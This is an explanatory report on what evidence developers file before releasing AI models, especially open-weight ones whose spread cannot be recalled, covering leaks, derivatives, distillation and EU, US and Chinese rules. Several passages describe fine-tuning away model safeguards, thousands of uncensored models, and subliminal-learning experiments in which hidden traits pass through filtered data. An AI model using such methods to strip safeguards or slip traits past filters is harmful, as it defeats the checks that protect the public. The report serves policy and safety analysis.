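# Evidence required before releasing AI models whose effects are hard to undo

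## What is pre-release evidence, and who asks for it?

Pre-release evidence is the information that an AI developer gathers about a model before people outside the company can use it. It includes test results, descriptions of the training, findings by outside examiners and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. A dossier is all the evidence that a developer submits about one model. Developers often publish part of it as a "system card" or "model card", which accompanies the release and describes what the model does and how they tested it. They may give other parts to a government office in confidence.

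Pre-release evidence matters most when the developer cannot reverse the release. Anyone who downloads a model can keep it, even if the developer later learns that it is dangerous. Governments, researchers and companies disagree about how much evidence a developer should have to provide before release and who should judge it.

### Weights, training and safeguards

A modern AI model is a network of small processing units, arranged in layers, that pass signals to one another. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Large models have billions or trillions of weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

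*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a model into stages. The most expensive is pre-training, when the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller and more selective set of data, which changes the model's existing weights. A medical company might, for instance, fine-tune a general-purpose model (one able to do many tasks) on radiological images. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones, so many people who couldn't build such a model can change one.

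Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from doing harm or helping others to do it. Some are trained into the weights, such as refusals of certain requests. Others surround the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model answers, or monitoring that picks out suspicious accounts. A person who downloads the weights can try to fine-tune the refusals away and can run the model without the surrounding measures. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) discuss such filters in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They concede that anyone with the weights can trivially disable the filters, but consider them useful against accidents and unskilled abusers.

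### From hosted access to downloadable weights

Developers release models in several ways, which differ mainly in who holds the weights. Bengio and colleagues place these on a scale from models that nobody outside the company can access to models whose every component is public.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Change or delete the model at will |
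| Hosted application | Use the model through one product, such as an image generator | Fix the model for everyone, block users, withdraw it |
| Hosted, with a programming interface (API) | Build their own products on the model | The same |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Make customised versions through the developer's interface | The same, including for the customised versions |
| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model on their own computers | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
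| Fully open | All of that, and also study and reuse the training data and code | The same as for open-weight |

Users can reach a hosted model only through servers that its developer or a partner controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. People often call open-weight models "open source", although most of their developers keep the training data and training code private, and some attach licence restrictions. These restrictions are often weakly enforced. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite licence terms that forbade it.

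A developer can move down the table but not back up, because it can publish a hosted model's weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards. Some developers therefore use staged release, widening access in steps and reviewing the evidence at each one. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI broadened hosted access, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

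### What a dossier can answer

Pre-release evidence can cover what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what anyone could do if either assessment proved wrong.

Evaluators test what a model can do by giving it tasks related to dangerous uses, such as attacking computer systems or working with pathogens. Even an inconclusive result can change a decision. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

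Evidence about safeguards comes from people who try to defeat them. For a hosted model, these testers attack the system that customers will use, including its filters and monitoring. This provides little evidence about an open-weight model, because its users can remove the filters and retrain the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the developer should instead assess what a well-resourced outsider could get the model to do by altering its weights.

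Releases that are hard to undo differ from others in what the developer can do about a mistake. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the usual remedies when a risk stays unacceptable, which are to add further protections, halt deployment or recall the model from the market. The developer of a hosted model can do all of these, so it can still respond to an error in its tests. Once the weights are public, recall is impossible and new protections reach only the users who choose to install them. The evidence for releasing an open-weight model therefore has to support a decision that nobody can reverse, and Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set lower limits for such models. A capability that is tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish. Hosted releases are not fully reversible either, because other developers can train new models on their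 outputs, a technique called distillation.

### Four duties, from reporting to approval

Laws and proposals differ in what they require a developer to do with its evidence. The mildest requirement is to publish a report. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful models that rely on transparency, safety frameworks (a company's written plan for managing serious risks) and incident reporting, as AEI describes in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If a law requires only publication, readers judge the evidence, and a developer can comply and release its model even if the evidence is thin.

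A duty to notify lets an authority assess the evidence about a model, but unless another law gives it the power to act, the authority can do little more than ask for what is missing. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the government on models above a certain size. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the reporting threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in a training run; the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" from 10^25. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 invites companies to show the government their most capable models early, for a review of up to 30 days. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the review is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a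 launch. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the order also exempts open-weight models from US companies, which would leave out the releases that are hardest to reverse.

Registration goes further by requiring the developer to register the product and submit its dossier to an authority before marketing it, though the developer need not wait for a decision on safety. EU law already requires this for chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed the same for advanced AI models. Developers would file details such as the model's size, its training data and computing power, the results of any safety tests and their plans for monitoring after release. The scheme would not require a licence or set a safety standard. Developers would face a fine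 set as a percentage of annual turnover if they failed to register a model, and businesses would have to check that any model they use is on the register. An incomplete file could therefore keep a model out of commercial use, but worrying test results in a complete file would not.

In an approval regime, a developer cannot lawfully release a model until an authority approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes a system based on the US agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, in which AI developers would have to make the case for safety themselves. The MONITOR Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require approval before an advanced model is released. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review has become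 less voluntary in practice. Under approval, the authority judges the evidence and can block a release because doubts remain, whereas the milder duties usually let the developer go ahead.

Real schemes mix these elements. Different people can test a model and decide whether to release it. The MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations for testing, whereas the rival SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. The duty can also begin before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment or a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough), and in time perhaps seek approval before training starts.

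### Who reads the evidence

The developer needs the evidence to decide whether to release the model. It starts out knowing much more than outsiders about which data went into the model, what went wrong during development and how the internal tests turned out. It has legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, including intellectual property and security. It also has a commercial reason to release quickly, since each delay for further testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

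Outside evaluators want access to the model. Tse and colleagues argue that auditing an open-weight model requires its weights and a view of its internal states, because an evaluator who can only send questions to a hosted version cannot see what the model would do after someone had altered it.

An authority first needs to know which models exist and who is responsible for them. McKernon and colleagues compare collecting this information to registering a company, which identifies someone who can accept legal papers for it. It also helps if the authority can compare dossiers, but each company currently sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists applying these criteria consistently as an unsolved problem.

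Downstream developers, who build products on other people's models, inherit any flaws in those models. They need to know how well a model's safeguards will hold up after they modify it, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Tse and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice, a company that changes a model significantly enough becomes its "provider", so downstream developers may also take on duties of their own.

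The public mostly wants assurance about risks that it did not choose. Much of that public lives in other countries, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern. Full publication would serve the public best, but details of a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard could also help an attacker. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) face the same problem with models that companies run in-house. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they weigh the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure to inform both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

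### Proof and delay

The main dispute is over what to do when the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early but leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait.

People who want evidence before an irreversible release argue that a developer who holds back a safe model can still publish it later, but cannot retrieve a dangerous model after publishing it. Özcan and colleagues say developers should release a model openly only if they have credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but say this is not evidence of safety. Without systematic testing beforehand, people may discover that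 a model was too dangerous only after it has been released and misused.

Their opponents doubt that anyone can supply such proof. Bengio and colleagues themselves write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours, and testers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A rule that demanded certainty would amount to a ban on open release. Delay can also do harm, some of it permanent. Open-weight models serve organisations that must keep sensitive data on their own premises, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and security teams that use them to find and repair software flaws. If criminals exploit a flaw during a six-month review, releasing the model afterwards does not undo the damage. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation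 and Security*, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

Both sides can cite the weakness of current tests, one as a reason to delay release and the other as a reason not to make release depend on them. A less demanding standard than proof of safety is to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A developer whose model does nothing new would then need to provide little evidence. Bengio and colleagues caution that marginal risk is difficult to estimate, that the estimates depend on context, and that a series of releases can greatly increase total risk even if each adds an acceptable amount.

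## Why can the effects of some released models not be undone?

A developer that withdraws a model can delete its own files and close its own service, but it cannot remove copies of the weights that other people already have, models they built from those copies, pictures and text the model produced, or the habits of people who used it every day. Persistence is how long a model or its effects last after the developer tries to stop them. Spread is how far they travel beyond the original release. Effects persist or spread by five main routes, some of which apply to hosted models as well as open-weight ones.

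| Route | What outlasts a withdrawal | Does it affect hosted models? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | The model itself | Only if the weights leak or someone steals them |
| Derivatives | Altered versions of the model | Rarely, because customised versions stay on the developer's servers |
| Training on outputs | Abilities and traits in other models | Yes |
| Outputs in circulation | Images, text and code | Yes |
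| Dependence | Attachments, routines and products built around the model | Yes, and often more strongly |

### Copies of the weights

A model's weights are ordinary computer files. A copy works as well as the original and runs without contacting the developer. A developer's controls over a hosted model have no effect on a copy on someone else's computer.

Meta lost control of a model in 2023 when its weights leaked. On 24 February it offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server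 to shut down. Users quickly put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news account of the leak. Meta filed takedown requests, but copies survived. An unofficial copy of the smallest version, on Hugging Face's *llama 7B* page, later recorded 193,615 downloads in one month. According to the page, the copy is only for people to whom Meta has already granted access.

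Microsoft acted faster in April 2024 but fared no better. On 15 or 16 April (accounts differ), a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Microsoft deleted it within hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that company policy required a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, after testing whether it could, for example, create violent or disturbing content. In an apology on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure.

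By then, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. Hugging Face's file history dates one of these copies to 16 April, the day of the apology. That copy's Hugging Face page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, shows 9,808 downloads in a single month, but the count is undated. Companies were also selling access. OctoAI's *Toxicity Test Results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says the company had only just begun hosting the model when Microsoft withdrew it, and includes an invitation to try it. The *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, lists 18 November 2026 as the last day any provider served it, two years and seven months after the withdrawal.

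Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test, not because it had found the model dangerous, so the case is evidence about recalling models rather than about harm. Microsoft noticed its mistake within hours, had a clear reason to act and controlled the official pages, but people went on using the model for years. The end of commercial hosting also suggests a practical limit to how long a model stays in use. People stop paying to run an old model when better ones exist, even if the files survive. That is reassuring if the worry is careless or offensive output, but less so if the model can help with something dangerous, because an attacker can use an old model if it is good enough.

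### What a recall can achieve

Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy of a model, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each copy has a 99% chance of being deleted. On average, 10 copies survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If there were only a handful of copies, the same rate of compliance would usually eliminate them all.

| Copies at the start | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
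|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

For an even chance of eliminating all 1,000 copies of a released model, each copy would have to disappear with probability 0.9993. One surviving copy is enough to undo the recall, because its holder can upload it again. If ten surviving copies are each downloaded 100 times, there are 1,000 new copies.

The calculation assumes that each copy is deleted or kept independently of the others. The average of ten survivors doesn't depend on this assumption, but the chance of complete success does. If all 1,000 copies were on one website, and the site had a 99% chance of deleting everything on request, the recall would succeed completely 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, all 1,000 copies would survive, so the average would still be ten. If instead ten of the 1,000 holders were certain to keep their copies and the rest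 were certain to delete theirs, the average would again be ten, but the recall would never succeed completely.

Many public copies of a released model are held by a few hosts and accounts, which can remove large numbers at once. But no host can remove copies on private disks, and the developer doesn't know how many of those there are.

Download counts give only a rough idea of how widely a model has spread. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. By March 2026, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942.1 million times and Meta's Llama models 476.0 million times. The report's regional counts for all the models add up to 2.04 billion, six times the figure a year earlier, although it also gives a total of more than 3 billion. These figures count any request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests can inflate them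 by fetching the same small model repeatedly. There could therefore be far fewer independent holders than downloads. But a company may download a model once and serve it to many customers, so the number of people affected could be far higher than the number of downloads. For a popular model, even a tiny fraction of these downloads would exceed the 1,000 copies in the example.

### Derivatives

People who download a model often publish modified versions of it. They may fine-tune it, merge it with another model, or quantise it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer. Each of these versions contains a full set of weights, so it still works if the original is deleted. People may also train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original, which gives its users a reason to keep the original available. The unofficial LLaMA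 copy on Hugging Face has 590 adapters.

Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public model repositories (pages that each hold one model's files) on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Users had created more than 730,000 of these in the previous six months. Not all are derivatives, and the site records a model's ancestry only if its maker declares it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these declarations to draw family trees across 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One language model from IBM, Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own, so most of the family grew from two altered versions that IBM may never have examined. Models at least two alterations removed from the original account for 7% of downloads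 on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

Information about a model tends to get lost as people modify and redistribute it. Laufer and colleagues found that descendants usually have shorter documentation than their parents, often from a template, and that licences tend to shift from restrictive to permissive terms, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. A warning or use restriction that the developer attaches to the original may therefore never reach someone who downloads a later descendant. Tse and colleagues describe fingerprints, identifying signals in the weights that could help trace derivatives to their source, but note that these are harder to preserve once people can alter the model.

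Most of a model's downloads can come from third parties. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper on a group of open-weight reasoning models, reports about 33,000 downloads from the official pages by April 2026 and about 63,600 downloads of other people's versions, mostly quantised ones. If the developers had deleted every official page, they would have removed the source of only about a third of the downloads.

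The same system distributes models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. More than 1,000 accounts produced the models, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so removing a single account can eliminate hundreds of copies from the site. One account that had published 936 of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models. 10a Labs still expects the models to persist, because other accounts and download sites hold versions of them.

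Someone without the skill to remove a model's safeguards can download a version from which another person has removed them. Tse and colleagues point out that removing a frontier model's safeguards may take a professional team, but the altered model is then available to anyone with enough computing power to run it. This is one reason to test what a model can do after outsiders have altered its weights.

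### Models trained on a model's outputs

Distillation trains a new model, the "student", on the answers of an existing one, the "teacher". The student has its own weights and works without the teacher once training ends. It may also differ from the teacher in size and structure. Customers of a hosted model can save its answers and train a student on them after the developer has withdrawn the teacher.

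A teacher model can pass on more to a student model than the student's developer intended. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher to favour cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In some cases the student answers "cat" much more often than before, although the word never appeared in its training data.

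If this happened reliably, a developer could not remove an unwanted trait from a teacher's outputs by reading and filtering them, and a defect could persist after the model it arose in was withdrawn. Nief and colleagues doubt that it is reliable. They repeated the experiment with the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B and found that the effect depended on the method of fine-tuning. It appeared with LoRA, a common technique that trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, but only when the adapter was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

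The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

Later experiments weaken part of this objection. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all its weights. To test whether teacher and student must be related, they compared each group of students with control students trained on an unaltered model's numbers, and counted how many students in the group gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

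When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two came from different model families, 14% passed, with a median increase of 2.5 points, which is still more than chance would produce. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families, OLMo and Qwen, in tests with cats, dogs and tigers.

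Hidden transfer is therefore most plausible between closely related models, such as two derivatives of one open-weight model. Many derivatives share a parent, and Lambert and Brand attribute 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 to Qwen models. However, the experiments mostly concern harmless preferences in small models and don't establish how often a dangerous trait would transfer unnoticed in commercial training.

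Ordinary distillation is the more reliable route because it is designed to transfer abilities. Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer, with less training, when the student model learned from the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to each possible next word or word fragment. Open weights make distillation easier because anyone who has them can calculate all these probabilities, whereas the developer of a hosted model can withhold them and supply only the text.

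### Outputs that remain in circulation

Deleting a model doesn't delete what people have already made with it. If someone uses an image generator to make an intimate deepfake, a realistic fake image of a real person, the image remains after the generator is deleted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act on notices of illegal content, but removing the image from one platform doesn't remove copies held elsewhere, and anyone who has saved it can post it again.

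The developer of a hosted image generator can close a user's account and block similar requests, which limits further images but doesn't retrieve those already made. It can also build a watermark or another label into each output. Tse and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can run it without any labelling, or fine-tune the labelling away, which makes its outputs harder for platforms to recognise.

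When a model's weights are open, people also keep the means to make new images. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 model versions adapted to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 deepfake models they examined closely, 96% targeted women. Some depicted celebrities, and others depicted people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many had tags or descriptions that indicated a sexual purpose, which the sites' rules forbade.

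These figures count generators, each of which can make any number of images. A download doesn't show whether anyone used the generator to harm the person it depicts. Private groups also exchange models that a search of public sites would miss. Still, the study shows how people can turn a general image model, harmless in most uses, into thousands of tools for targeting particular people.

### Users who come to depend on a model

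People can come to depend on a model for work or emotional support, and withdrawing it then harms them. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users protested, some because they preferred the older model's style or had built routines around it, and others because they felt they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and users protested again.

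OpenAI could switch off GPT-4o in ChatGPT for everyone, but it could not undo the attachment users had formed to the model, and it restored the model for a time because they objected. A developer that had found a safety problem in a popular model could face the same pressure. Businesses depend on a hosted model in a more practical way when they build products on it, because they have to test and adjust those products again when the model changes.

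Withdrawing a hosted model can disrupt the people who depend on it more than withdrawing an open-weight one. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer stops offering it. Those downloaded copies are also why a dangerous open-weight model cannot be recalled.

### Persistence, spread and severity

How long an effect lasts and how far it spreads are poor indicators of its severity, meaning how much it harms the people it reaches. A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Chemical regulators similarly assess how long a substance lasts separately from how toxic it is.

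The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in Laufer and colleagues' data was Falconsai's detector of explicit images, which websites can use to moderate posts. Its developer could not recall it, but nobody has an obvious reason to want that. Most open models are just as persistent but have spread very little. Wu and colleagues found that only 66,909 of 967,002 repositories had two or more "likes" from users. All of these repositories were at least six months old and large enough to be likely to contain a model. Models with fewer likes could survive indefinitely on a few disks and affect almost nobody.

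GPT-4o reached a huge number of people through ChatGPT, but OpenAI could remove it from the service in a day. A deepfake generator that depicts one private person may have only a handful of users, but it can do that person severe and lasting harm. Some models have wide reach, do severe harm and are hard to withdraw. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

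A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to estimate persistence, spread and severity separately, and some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Persistence is the easiest to predict, because the developer can assume that some copies will survive. Spread depends on how useful other people find the model, which may become clear only after release. Severity can rise years later, when someone invents a new way to use or alter weights that are already public. 10a Labs counted about 89 new models without safeguards a month before an automated tool for removing safeguards appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. People could also apply the tool to models published before it existed.

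## What must developers file before release today?

The EU, the United States and China all gather evidence about some AI models before release, but none has a procedure for deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights. Their rules grew out of other concerns. The EU wants to limit large-scale harm from the most capable models, the US government worries mainly about hacking, and the Chinese government wants to control what chatbots tell the public. California and New York have developers publish their evidence and leave readers to judge it.

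| Rules as of December 2026 | Models covered | What the developer provides | To whom | When | Must release wait for a decision? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | A notification, then a Safety and Security Model Report | The European Commission's AI Office | Notification within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will; report by market launch | No | Covered |
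| US: Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities, above a classified threshold | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No, and taking part is voluntary | US models reportedly exempt |
| California: SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report | The public | Before or at deployment | No | Covered |
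| New York: RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a statement of ownership | The public and a state office | Before or at deployment | No | Covered |
| China: generative AI measures | Services for the public that could sway opinion | A security assessment with test results | The Cyberspace Administration | Before the service opens | Yes, in practice | Covered as a service, but not as a download |

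### Notifying the European Commission

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train falls into this class unless its developer can show otherwise.

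The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current legal text on notification, gives the developer two weeks to report such a model. The period starts when the model reaches the threshold, or earlier if the developer knows that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' reasoning that developers can predict the size of a training run because they reserve computing power well ahead of it. The recital is also one of the few places in the Act that acknowledge that some releases are hard to undo. It attaches special importance to early notice of models that a developer plans to release openly, because the law may be harder to enforce after publication.

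In the notification, the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but not whether it is safe. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. The Commission can also designate models that developers did not report, or act on an alert from its scientific panel.

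Article 55 of the Act then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The Act exempts many open-source developers from documentation duties, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and Article 55 applies to those models even if the developer publishes the weights.

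Lawyers disagree about how early these duties start. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before market launch. On this reading, a developer could train and test a dangerous model for months without having to give the Commission an evaluation. For an open-weight model, the evidence would be due on the day of release, which is also when the release becomes irreversible.

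### The EU's Model Report, item by item

Article 55 is short, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) fills in the detail. The Code is voluntary, but signing and following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. The Code's central document is the Safety and Security Model Report, the EU's version of a dossier.

| Part of the report | What the developer has to include |
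|---|---|
| The model and its behaviour | Its architecture, abilities and tendencies, and how the developer trained it; how people use it or probably will; each version on offer or in use, and how the risks differ between them; how the developer wants it to behave, including topics to refuse and the system prompt |
| Reasons for going ahead | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin; the foreseeable conditions in which that case would fail; how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders had a say |
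| Risks and protections | How the developer identified and estimated the risks, and its assumptions about use; all relevant test results and methods; at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test; the access and resources that testers had; the safeguards and their limits; security measures; development plans for the next six months |
| Outside reports | Available reports from outside evaluators, and why the developer chose them or used none |
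| Changes in the wider risk picture | News that could affect how the AI Office assesses risk, such as an architecture that gets more ability from the same computing power |

Two of these items matter particularly for open-weight models. In the part on risks, the developer must compare the model's risk when protections are in place with its risk when "fully elicited", meaning after technical work to bring out everything the model can do. Users of an open-weight model can remove the protections, so the second estimate is closer to the risk the public will face. The Code also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model, so a developer cannot assess only the version it sells.

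The other item is a list of the conditions under which the case for release would fail. A developer might write that its reasoning assumes nobody finds a cheap way to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. If someone later does, the developer of an open-weight model can revise its report but cannot recall the weights.

### Deadlines under the Code

The AI Office must receive the report by the time the developer places the model on the market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. Under the Code, the developer may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It writes and applies the criteria itself, with a safety margin for errors such as tests that understate the model's abilities.

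A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report straight away, covering its reasons for going ahead and any changes in the wider risks. The test results, random samples and description of the safeguards can come in the full report.

The Code's grace period also applies to developers who publish model weights, so their filings could arrive after the first copies have spread too widely to be recalled. Copies of WizardLM-2 spread that widely within about a day.

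Developers also have to update the report when something seriously weakens their case for release, such as an incident, new tools that make the model more capable, or better testing methods. They give the AI Office access to each update within five business days of approving it internally. For their most capable models, developers send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is due within a month. If the developer itself changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

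### The shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can do less work if its new model resembles one that has already passed an assessment. The Code sets conditions for both models, and the developer applies them separately to each systemic risk.

The older model, which the Code calls a safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment, with its report already filed with the AI Office. The developer must also know the older model well enough to compare the two. Under the Code, this condition counts as met for the developer's own models, and for others only when the developer has all the information needed to assess them fully, including the weights. Finally, there must be no reasonable grounds for thinking that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

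The newer model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the older one on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small increases that add no material risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other grounds for thinking it higher.

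A developer that meets these conditions does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it meets them for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates. If the older model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another that qualifies or give up the exemption.

This is a form of marginal-risk assessment, and for hosted models it saves effort without an obvious loss. It is harder to apply when the older model is hosted and the newer one is open-weight. Even if the two scored identically on every benchmark, users could remove the open-weight model's safeguards, and the developer could not recall it. The Code's third condition covers abilities, tendencies and safeguards but not the method of release. A careful developer would still have to reject the comparison under the first condition, because downloadable weights create new routes to misuse.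 An explicit rule that a hosted model cannot serve as the reference for an open-weight one would remove the ambiguity.

### The first requests for information

Until August 2026, the European Commission could not enforce these duties. It relied on talks with companies about how to improve risk assessments, which it calls technical compliance dialogues in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most of the relevant companies had signed the Code by August 2026. The Commission intends to keep using these talks first and to hold its formal powers in reserve.

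Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office made its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of systemic-risk models, Mätzler writes, got extra questions about Article 55. Companies that haven't signed the Code have to show in another way that they meet the article's requirements.

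Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after public release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not say who received the safety questions. A company that ignores a formal request risks a fine.

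Weights get out through either theft or deliberate publication. The Commission asked about theft within weeks of gaining its powers, but Virkkunen's account of the requests includes no question about deliberate publication.

### The US government's voluntary review

Developers in the United States do not have to file anything with the federal government before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites companies to let officials examine certain models.

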